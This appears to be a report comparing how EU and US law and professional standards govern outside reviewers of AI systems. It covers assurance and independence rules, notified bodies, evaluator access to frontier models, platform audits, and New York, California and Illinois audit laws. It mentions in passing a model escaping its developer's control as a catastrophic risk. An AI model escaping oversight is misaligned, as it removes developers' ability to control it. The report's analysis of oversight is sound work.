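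In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner carries out steps agreed with the client, and sometimes with others, and reports the factual findings without a conclusion. The client can therefore steer the work away from a problem. If the hiring-software company agreed only to tests for differences by sex and race, the practitioner could truthfully report finding none and would have no duty to look at age. In an assurance engagement, the practitioner decides which procedures are necessary.

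Agreed-upon procedures are not assurance under ISAE 3000. In the United States, however, they are one of three types of attestation engagement, according to the insurer CAMICO, so an American "attestation report" may contain no opinion. Many technical evaluations of AI resemble agreed-upon procedures more than assurance, because the evaluator follows a set procedure and describes what happened.

An opinion also has a date, after which the practitioner has no duty to keep checking. A practitioner who later learns of a fact that might have changed the report must still respond. If the company retrains its software a week after the report, the opinion provides no assurance about the new version.

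### Independence rules for these engagements

The IESBA code has separate independence rules for audits of accounts (Part 4A) and for most other assurance (Part 4B). An opinion on AI would normally come under Part 4B, which ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026) reproduces. Practitioners must be independent of the responsible party even if someone else pays. For example, if an employer hires a firm to examine a vendor's software, the firm must be independent of the vendor.

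Part 4B bans some things outright. The firm, the members of the assurance team and their immediate families may not hold any direct financial interest in the client, even one share, or a material indirect interest. The firm may not charge a contingent fee, such as a bonus for a clean opinion, or take on management responsibilities related to the subject, such as operating the ranking system or deciding which recommendations the company should implement.

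The practitioner must judge whether it depends too heavily on one client's fees. The fixed percentages in IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-Related Provisions* apply only to clients whose financial statements the firm audits or reviews. The limits are stricter for public interest entities, such as listed companies.

| Client | Share of the firm's total fees | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| Audit client that is not a public interest entity | Over 30% in each of five consecutive years | Consider having an outside accountant or professional body review the work |
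| Audit client that is a public interest entity | Over 15% in each of two consecutive years | Consider an outside review before issuing the opinion; normally resign after five years |
| Client for other assurance, including on AI | No fixed figure | Judge whether the threat is acceptable, and address it if not |

A small firm can therefore earn 60 per cent of its income from one AI developer and give an assurance opinion on that developer's model without exceeding any limit. It would have to explain why a reasonable and informed third party would accept this, which might be difficult. The code suggests finding more clients, but there are few frontier developers.

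The rules on other services are also looser than the ban on certifiers giving advice. Part 4B treats a firm's earlier work on the same controls as a self-review threat. The firm may be able to reduce this threat by using different staff and an uninvolved reviewer, provided that the client's managers made the decisions. If no safeguard is good enough, the firm must give up either the advisory work or the assurance engagement. A large accounting firm could therefore sell both services to one AI company and judge for itself whether its safeguards work.

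There is also no fixed cooling-off or rotation period. The firm must be independent during the engagement and throughout the period that the information covers. If the company engages a firm in March 2026 to report on its 2025 selection rates, the firm must consider its relationships with the company since 1 January 2025. If it did forbidden work for the company in that time, it may accept the engagement only after reducing the threat to its independence to an acceptable level.

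### Practitioners who are not accountants

An AI testing company may use ISAE 3000 without employing an accountant, but it must meet the same conditions as accountants do. Its staff must follow the IESBA code, or professional or legal requirements that are at least as demanding. Its quality management must likewise follow the accountants' rules or requirements that are at least as demanding. The person in charge needs extensive training and practice in assurance, and enough knowledge of AI to take responsibility for the conclusion. The report must name any requirements the company applied in place of the accountants' rules.

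A lab does not meet these conditions merely by having a conflict-of-interest policy it wrote for itself. Under them, an accounting firm may hire a machine learning specialist, but it must assess the specialist's competence and objectivity and remains fully responsible for the conclusion. IAASB (2026) has amended the rules on outside experts for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

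Sustainability reporting shows how accountants and other professions might work under common rules. TXCPA's *IAASB Approves New Standard on Sustainability Assurance* (2025) reports that certified public accountants do only 23 per cent of American sustainability assurance, and that consultants, engineers and others do the rest. IESBA responded with an ethics standard for all practitioners, which takes effect on 15 December 2026. IESBA's *Technical Overview* (2025) says that audit firms, conformity assessment bodies and others can use the standard.

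The standard requires the same independence as an audit of accounts for sustainability reports that follow a general-purpose framework and that the law requires or the company publishes to support users' decisions. When the client is a public interest entity, the practitioner may not provide any other service that might create a self-review threat. The practitioner must also step down if fees from such a client exceed a threshold, according to IESBA (2025). For other sustainability reports, accountants must follow Part 4B, while non-accountants are only "encouraged" to do so.

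A similar standard for AI would close the gap on fees and hold a testing lab and an accounting firm to the same rules. Three difficulties would remain:

- AI has no general-purpose reporting framework, so IESBA would need another way to decide which engagements deserve the strictest rules.
- A standard needs someone to impose it. IESBA's *Sustainability Reporting and Assurance* listed ten jurisdictions that had adopted the sustainability standard by June 2026, with the United States still considering it. In several of the ten, the accountancy institute adopted it, which may not bind engineers or software testers.
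- Readers may not be able to tell which rules a practitioner followed. Under IAASB and IESBA's *Joint IAASB IESBA FAQs on Sustainability Assurance* (2025), a report states that the practitioner is independent under the code but need not specify whether the audit-level rules or the lighter ones applied.

### Criteria in actual engagements

The audits of very large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, which cover recommendation and content moderation systems among other things, are an early large-scale use of this framework on algorithms. Brown reports that the European Commission based its audit method on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. Most of the requirements concerned procedures, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. The big accounting firms could handle those, but they struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved. They had to derive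 criteria from the law, and each firm added its own tests of what was sufficient. Two platforms with clean opinions may therefore have met quite different standards.

Software buyers are more likely to come across a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a service provider's controls under AICPA's attestation standards. AICPA's criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. An employer could learn from a SOC 2 report whether the hiring-software company protects applicants' data, but a ranking system can be secure and work as intended and still mark down older applicants.

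### Does AI need assurance standards of its own?

Brown argues that the profession has already worked out independence, evidence and reporting, and that designing new versions for AI wastes time and risks producing something weaker. In Brown's view, AI assurance mainly lacks suitable criteria for how AI systems behave. Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells AI audits and lobbied for the Commission's approach, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, the platform audits support the argument, because the firms that did them could organise the work and write the reports but lacked technical criteria.

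Esther Mallowah of ICAEW saw a larger gap, noting in 2025 that "no overarching and comprehensive AI assurance framework exists". Brundage and colleagues proposed a separate scale of AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers.

Brown also concedes that, besides the missing criteria, there are few practitioners with both assurance and technical skills and no agreement on what counts as sufficient evidence about a system whose outputs vary. Suppose a practitioner gives the hiring software 200 test applications from older people and it recommends 48 of them, or 24 per cent. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 200), or about 6 percentage points either way. With 5,000 applications it would be about 1.2 points. ISAE 3000 lets the practitioner judge how large a sample is enough, and two competent practitioners could easily choose different sizes.

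The history of sustainability assurance also counts against relying on the general standard alone. ISAE 3000 gave sustainability reports as an example of its use in 2013, yet the IAASB later wrote a dedicated standard for them, ISSA 5000. That standard built on existing work, and ISAE 3000 itself allows for additional standards on particular subjects. A similar standard for AI could keep the existing parties, levels of assurance and forms of conclusion, and add guidance on sampling, variable outputs and updates. This seems more sensible than leaving each firm to improvise or inventing a new profession.

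The independence rules may also need additions. Part 4B lets practitioners judge for themselves whether they depend too heavily on one client's fees, which is a weak protection where a few wealthy developers buy most of the work. An AI standard could adopt the 15 per cent limit on fees from one client that applies to audits of listed companies, but most specialist evaluators would probably exceed it, and frontier developers might then struggle to find a qualified reviewer.

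## What does European law require of outside reviewers?

European Union law provides for outside review of AI in three places. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires some high-risk systems to pass an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for this work. A code of practice under the same Act asks developers of the most capable general-purpose models to let independent evaluators test them. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo a yearly audit. The code is voluntary, but the other two reviews are mandatory, unlike certificates and assurance opinions, which companies can choose not to buy.

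These rules do not cover every AI system that the AI Act classes as high-risk. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, does not need any of the three reviews.

### Which high-risk systems need an outside assessment

The AI Act defines high-risk systems in two ways. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including biometrics, hiring, credit scoring and exam marking. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. AI that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if that law requires a third-party assessment. *Article 43* (European Commission) determines who must assess a system before the provider, usually the company that developed it, may sell it.

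| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring and other Annex III uses apart from biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometrics | A notified body |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A | Whoever the product law requires |

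The hiring-software company therefore checks its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. Employers could easily mistake that mark for outside approval. If a notified body has taken part, its identification number follows the mark, so buyers can look for that number.

The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to hiring and the other Annex III uses by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Evidence on how well self-assessment prevents harm will be hard to get. Authorities can inspect a company after its product is on sale, but if hiring software marks down everyone who graduated before 2000, the fault may go unnoticed for years unless somebody complains.

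Whether a provider of a high-risk biometric system needs a notified body depends on harmonised standards, European technical standards that providers can follow to show that they meet the law. These standards are late. Where neither they nor the Commission's own common specifications exist, every such provider must go to a notified body. A provider that fully applies the standards or specifications may assess itself, so outsiders may well examine a smaller share of biometric systems as the standards improve. A detailed standard leaves a company less room for error, but nobody outside the company has to confirm beforehand that it followed the standard correctly.

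Product manufacturers have a similar option. Under the 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a manufacturer does not need a notified body merely because it has added AI to a product. If the product law lets manufacturers that follow harmonised standards do without a notified body, they can still do so, provided that they also apply standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements. Where medical device law requires a notified body for software that looks for tumours in scans, that body checks compliance with the AI requirements in the same assessment.

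### New dates and few ready reviewers

The amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2026) also postponed these duties. They apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products under Annex I from 2 August 2028. The legislators said they delayed the duties because standards were not ready and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that designate and supervise notified bodies.

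Systems already on the market are exempt for longer. A company that sells the first unit of a face-recognition system in November 2027 can keep selling that model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. Some companies may therefore rush products to market before the rules apply, or delay improvements afterwards.

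The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Notification* that an authority must verify a certifier and designate it as a notified body, then inform the Commission and the other member states. Accreditation is an earlier step and does not make a certifier a notified body. BSI (2026) announced in March that the Dutch accreditation council had given it temporary accreditation for biometric AI. DEKRA, a testing and certification company, obtained accreditation from the same council and describes itself as the first laboratory accredited under the Act. The Commission publishes the official list of notified bodies, which is a better guide for buyers than a certifier's press release.

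Designation has started slowly. Team-NB complains in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that governments left almost two years for setting up national procedures "largely unused". Team-NB represents notified bodies for medical devices, which want an easy route to the new work, but the legislators cited the same delay.

The amendments temporarily allow notified bodies under the product laws in Section A of Annex I to assess AI in those products, if an authority has already checked their independence and competence against the relevant parts of the AI Act. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. They can make a single application under both laws where the product law provides for it.

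Each designation covers only certain types of AI, which the amendments list by code. One set of codes identifies the product or biometric use, and another the technology, such as systems that process images or text. A body with codes for medical devices and structured data could assess software that predicts complications from patients' records, but would need another code to assess software that reads X-rays. These codes are more specific than the competence rules for certifiers of AI management, which let a certifier set many of its own criteria for each technical area.

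### Independence of notified bodies

Article 31 of the AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of any other operator with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. The accountants' five threats do not include competition with the provider.

The Act bars the body, its top managers and its assessors from being directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and from representing anyone who is. The body may still use an assessed system that it needs for its own operations. The body and its staff must also avoid any activity that could conflict with their independence of judgement, particularly consultancy. The ban on design and marketing applies whether or not the system belongs to one of the body's clients, so it is wider than the ban on advice in ISO/IEC 42006.

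In other respects, Article 31 is less precise than the professional rules. It does not set a cooling-off period or limit the share of income that may come from one client. An engineer could leave a face-recognition company and immediately join the body that assesses its products. The body must have documented procedures to protect impartiality, which should keep the engineer from assessing the former employer's products, but it writes those procedures itself.

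Article 31 has no specific rule on assessors' pay either, although the EU's model provisions for product laws prohibit tying pay to the number of assessments or their results. A bonus for every certificate would still be hard to reconcile with the Act's general duty of impartiality. A bonus for finishing assessments quickly would be harder to challenge, though it could have much the same effect.

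Notified bodies must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with knowledge of the relevant types of AI. Article 33 allows them to subcontract work, whereas ISO/IEC 42006 forbids subcontracting for certification of AI management. Subcontractors must meet the requirements of Article 31, and the notified body must tell its authority about them, take full responsibility for their work and get the provider's agreement to use them. Requiring the provider's agreement protects trade secrets, but a provider could object to a laboratory known for being strict.

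### How a notified body assesses a system

*Annex VII* (European Commission) sets out the procedure for biometric systems. A company that sells a system for picking banned spectators out of a stadium crowd, for example, applies to a notified body of its choice and declares in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another. Notified bodies must also inform each other of refusals, so a company cannot easily try one after another until it finds a lenient assessor.

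The body first examines the company's quality management system, which covers how the company designs, tests and monitors its AI. This resembles an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. The body then examines the technical documentation of the particular system, and here it has much stronger rights than a certifier of AI management:

- It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, as far as its task requires, and may receive this access remotely.
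- It can demand more evidence or further tests from the company.
- If the company's tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself.
- It can gain access to the model, including its parameters, if every other reasonable means has proved insufficient and it gives reasons for its request.

Suppose the company claims that its system wrongly matches fewer than 1 in 10,000 innocent spectators. The body finds only 200 comparisons involving women over 60 in the test data, none of which produced a false match. With no errors in n independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. For 200 comparisons, that is 1.5 per cent, or 150 times the claimed rate. The body could ask for about 30,000 comparisons in this group, and run the tests itself if the company's new ones were poor.

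An outside reviewer would rarely need the model's parameters to find this fault. Allowing access to the model only as a last resort seems reasonable for a system with one narrow task and a measurable error rate. This limit would be a more serious obstacle with a general-purpose model, because tests can cover only a small part of what people may ask of it.

If the system meets the requirements, the body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states any conditions. Otherwise, the body must refuse the certificate and explain why in detail. If the problem is the training data, the company must retrain the system before applying again.

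The company must report planned changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether they require a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. A system that keeps learning after sale does not need a new assessment for changes that the company set out in advance and documented. The body also carries out periodic audits and may retest the system during them. A buyer therefore learns much more about a product from this certificate than from one for AI management.

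### Independent evaluation of general-purpose models

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm. It does not specify whether insiders or outsiders do the testing. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for outsiders, but signing it is voluntary. The European Union acknowledged in the 2026 amendments that such codes have limited legal effect. If the Commission has judged a code adequate, however, developers can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act.

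In addition to their own testing, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, such as help with making biological weapons. The first of two exceptions applies when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, a suitable reference model on that risk. This would spare a developer from hiring evaluators for a minor update, but the developer makes the comparison itself.

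The second exception applies if the signatory looked early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. A signatory that uses this exception must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it can still release the model.

Evaluators qualify if they have expertise in the risk and experience in testing models, protect information properly, and agree to keep commercial secrets. Unlike the accountants' rules for audits of listed companies, the code sets no percentage limit on fees from one client. It also doesn't specify a cooling-off period.

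Evaluators should receive "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the code does not say what this means in practice. Appropriate measures may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, and Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each:

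| Standard in the code | Proposed access | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | The evaluator sends prompts, reads the answers and gets minimal information about the model | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| State of the art | The evaluator also gets limited access to internal data, such as the probabilities of words, and substantial information | A significant jump in capability |
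| More innovative | The evaluator gets full access to the model's internals, can train it further and receives comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

This is the researchers' interpretation, which does not bind the Commission. The level of access matters because an evaluator who can only send prompts may miss a dangerous ability that further training would bring out. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that deeper access creates a risk of leaks and takes up developers' staff time, but they think controls used in other industries, such as temporary accounts and document review rooms, can probably manage both problems.

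Lack of time can be just as limiting. Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, an evaluator can run tests it has already prepared but has little chance to design new ones when a result looks odd. The code's wording is vague, so it is hard to say whether a week would count as too short. Contracts between developers and evaluators usually settle such details.

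Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Act allows it to appoint independent experts for these evaluations. An expert appointed by the Commission would not depend on the developer's goodwill for access, and so would avoid much of the pressure faced by evaluators that developers hire.

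### Yearly audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act imposes its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The hiring-software company is far too small to qualify, but LinkedIn, which recommends jobs to its users, does. Article 37 requires each of these platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform complies with the Act, including its duties to assess and reduce the risks its algorithms create, and with any commitments it made under codes of conduct.

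Article 37 of the Digital Services Act contains some of the most exact independence rules in AI review. The auditor must not have provided the platform with non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to provide any for 12 months after it. An audit firm may not do these audits for the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. The firm's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

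A firm that helped a platform design its process for assessing the risks of job recommendations, and finished in June 2025, could not begin to audit that process until June 2026. If the audit ended in December 2026, the firm would have to turn down related consulting work until December 2027. This prevents a firm from using an audit to win a consulting contract on the same subject soon afterwards. But the bar covers only related services, so the firm may still earn large fees for the platform's tax work. Auditors could also grow too familiar with a client well within the ten-year limit.

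The Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/436 governs the audit method and requires reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants use. For each duty, the auditor has to analyse three risks: the inherent risk that the platform will breach it, the risk that the platform's controls will fail to prevent or catch the breach, and the risk that the auditor will miss it. Accountants often multiply these. If an auditor put the first at 80 per cent and the second at 50 per cent, and wanted no more than a 5 per cent chance of overlooking a breach, the third could be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5 per cent. The regulation does not prescribe such figures, but by similar reasoning the auditor has to test more when a platform's controls are weaker.

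Auditors can examine algorithmic systems using measurements, experiments and other checks. The platform must give them the data they need, explain its algorithms and provide access to staff, premises and testing environments. To audit job recommendations, for example, an auditor might create pairs of test profiles that differ only in age and compare the jobs shown to each. Or the auditor might read the platform's own fairness tests and check that someone approved them. Both methods provide evidence, but only the first shows directly what the algorithm does. The regulation gives auditors considerable freedom to choose their methods.

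The auditor must give one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Brown criticises these audits because each firm set its own tests of what was sufficient. A strict auditor may therefore add comments where a lenient one would not, so readers cannot safely rank platforms by these opinions.

A platform that receives anything other than a positive opinion must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month. It can decline to follow a recommendation, but it must justify that decision and describe any alternative steps it has taken.

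The audits now also have a role under the AI Act. When a platform contains an AI system, the 2026 amendments treat the platform's risk assessment and audit as the first place to look for problems with that system. The Commission's AI Office can still investigate separately. But officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so they may not be able to use an audit's negative findings in an AI Act case.

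### Who chooses the reviewer and who sees the report

| Rules | Who chooses the reviewer | Who receives the findings | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, notified bodies | Usually the provider | The provider; authorities and other notified bodies learn of refusals | For most biometric systems, a copy of the certificate in an EU database |
| Code of Practice | The developer | The developer, which includes available evaluators' reports in its own report to the AI Office | A summary of the developer's report, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
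| Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform, the Commission and the national regulator | The audit report, without confidential details, within three months of the platform receiving it |

The Digital Services Act requires by far the most public disclosure of the three. Researchers and journalists can read how an auditor reached an opinion and compare it with what they find on the platform. They can see from a notified body's certificate that a system passed, but not how narrowly. Platforms can remove confidential details from the public version of an audit report, but they must send regulators the full version and their reasons for each removal.

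Under all three sets of rules, the company under review normally chooses its reviewer. The two exceptions are for high-risk AI systems that need a third-party assessment. When the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions will use a biometric system, a public supervisory authority does the assessment instead of a notified body. When the AI Office supervises a system, for instance because it is part of a very large platform, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the assessment to a notified body acting on its behalf. The Commission can dismiss that body at once for inadequate work. The provider still pays the body directly, but cannot reward a lenient assessor by choosing it again.

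## What does American law require of outside reviewers?

No general federal law in the United States requires outside review of AI systems, so cities and states have written their own rules. New York City has enforced an audit requirement for hiring software since 2023. In 2026, Illinois ordered yearly audits of the largest AI developers, California passed two laws about auditors, and Connecticut created a pilot programme. The company that sells software for ranking job applicants needs no outside review under European law, but its customers in New York City must get one.

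### Who may audit hiring software in New York City

The bias audit that Local Law 144 requires must be no more than a year old, and the requirement covers promotions as well as hiring. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules. They define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything the audit covers, and they disqualify anyone who:

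- is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool;
- works for the vendor, or for an employer that uses the tool or wants to, at any point during the audit;
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in the vendor or such an employer at any point during the audit.

The first ban never expires, so an engineer who helped build the ranking software can never audit it. The other two apply only while the audit is under way, so a finance director at the vendor who had nothing to do with the tool could probably start auditing it the day after leaving. The vendor is allowed to pay for the audit, and the rules don't limit how much of the auditor's income comes from the vendor. Auditors need no licence or accreditation.

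### How the calculation works

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, then divides it by the highest rate of any group to get the impact ratio. If the software recommends 200 of 1,000 men and 140 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 20 and 14 per cent, and the women's impact ratio is 14 / 20 = 0.70. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women, but may leave out a category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

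If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This can hide a large gap at the top of the ranking. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men and 20 are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Federal guidelines issued in 1978 introduced a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.80 may indicate discrimination, and 0.70 is below that threshold. The employer may still keep using the software, without fixing it or explaining the gap, if it publishes a summary of the audit and gives candidates the required notice. But discrimination law still applies, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the published figure against the employer. An employer with a poor ratio therefore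 has a reason to avoid publishing it.

### How many employers complied

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5 per cent, and notices from 13.

The other 95 per cent may have complied with the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether the rules cover their tools, and an outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

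The New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

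The Comptroller's comparison is better evidence of weak enforcement than the students' count because two sets of officials examined the same companies. But the violations it found were only potential, and neither study tested whether the auditors were independent or had calculated the ratios correctly. Local Law 144 has one of the most exact procedures in AI review, but the procedure has been of limited use because employers judge whether the law applies to them and the city rarely checks.

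### California's voluntary designation

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws that regulate reviewers but do not require any company to hire one. SB 813 creates the title "independent verification organisation" (IVO) for auditors the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish application requirements and criteria, so the first designations may come after that date.

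An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. When writing its criteria, the agency must consider whether an applicant has technical experts, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from the reviewed company's control. An IVO may accept "reasonable market rates" from a company it assesses, but payment may not depend on the result. It must also be independent of that company in its operations and management. SB 813 doesn't limit how much of an IVO's income can come from one client, though the agency could set a limit in its criteria.

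A designated IVO must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in funding or governance that affect its independence. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking into account factors such as conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity.

The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that earlier versions of the bill were much more ambitious. One version would have let private organisations certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

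A later version would have created a state commission to write two levels of standards for AI systems, a minimum level for compliance with state law and an advanced level for safety. The state Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about every industry, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Legislators replaced the commission with working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which will help the agency identify standards. California should have criteria for choosing reviewers by 2028, but it may still lack criteria for judging the systems they review.

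### California's register of auditors

The second law, AB 1405, is compulsory for auditors (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. An audit of the hiring-software company's controls against unlawful discrimination would probably qualify. A laboratory that only measures how the software ranks test applications might not need to register.

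To register, an auditor describes its services, any accreditations, the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes this information but does not have to test the auditor's competence. The auditor must still assign each audit a team with the necessary skills.

The independence rules became stricter in some places and looser in others before enactment. The table compares the final law with the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) described in July 2025.

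| Subject | Bill in July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a job with the reviewed company | Forbidden for 12 months after the audit | Individuals may not seek or accept one while taking part in the audit |
| Auditing a former employer | Forbidden for 12 months | Forbidden for 12 months, but only for individuals who had a material role in the matter under audit |
| Auditing one's own work | No specific ban | Forbidden if the auditor materially designed, developed, implemented or operated it |
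| Financial and other ties | No financial interest apart from the audit fee | No financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Client's confidential information | Disclosure allowed only in listed cases | No specific rule |
| False statements in reports | Knowing, material ones forbidden | No specific ban, but the auditor must sign a statement that the audit followed the law |

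The most serious weakening is the loss of the 12-month ban after an audit. Without it, an auditor could accept a job at the reviewed company days after finishing a favourable report, as long as they had not discussed the job during the audit. But the ban on auditing one's own work addresses a conflict of interest that the earlier bill had left largely open.

The protection for whistleblowers survived, so an auditing firm may not stop its employees from reporting suspected violations to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the agency, or retaliate against them for doing so. Members of the public can also report misconduct. The agency may investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, it must give them written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

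Licensed accountants have to register too, but the law treats them as meeting its independence and reporting rules if they follow California's accountancy law and AICPA's ethics code and attestation standards. The state accountancy board, rather than the agency, investigates complaints against them. Accountants therefore don't have to follow two sets of rules, but clients will have to find out which set applied to their auditor.

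Each audit report must describe the scope, the results, and any gaps in the evidence or access. Where appropriate, it must also describe measures that would fix each deficiency. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier may not recommend specific solutions, so a sentence required in an audit report could break the rules in a certification report. Under AB 1405, the report goes to the reviewed company, and no one is required to publish it.

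### Yearly audits of frontier developers in Illinois

Of the three states with frontier AI laws (California, New York and Illinois), only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later, a covered developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

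The audit covers the main duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Each developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such risks include help with biological weapons and a model escaping its developer's control.

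The developer writes the framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, so it sets many of the criteria for its own audit. Suppose its framework requires extra security once a model can guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen. A model that can guide the novice through nine of ten steps doesn't reach the threshold. If the developer didn't add the extra security, an auditor could truthfully report that it had followed its framework, even if most biologists would have set the threshold lower.

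The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. SB 315 sets no cooling-off period, rotation period or limit on income from one client, and it does not expressly forbid auditors to review their own work. But it requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". A consultancy that had written a developer's framework would find it hard to argue that its audit of that framework met this standard.

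No public body approves the auditor in advance. The developer has to decide whether a candidate is competent and independent, even though it has an interest in the answer. The audit report must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, so outsiders can at least check the developer's choice afterwards.

Auditors must receive everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including full versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. The developer may require them to read sensitive material on its premises and may forbid them to copy it or take notes. Those limits protect secrets, but they make it harder for an auditor to document the evidence behind a conclusion and for another auditor to check that conclusion later.

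Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Even when those officials ask to see the report, the developer may redact it to protect trade secrets or security. EU regulators, by contrast, receive the full version of a large platform's audit.

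A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum first penalty is 0.2 per cent of that revenue, whereas the EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent. The damage to its reputation from having no audit to publish may well matter more to an Illinois developer than the fine.

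### Connecticut's pilot and New York's disclosure rule

Connecticut will test the IVO model in a small pilot under HB 5222. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the section creating the pilot takes effect on 1 October 2027, and the pilot ends on 31 March 2031. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations, and a research institute will evaluate the programme, according to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026).

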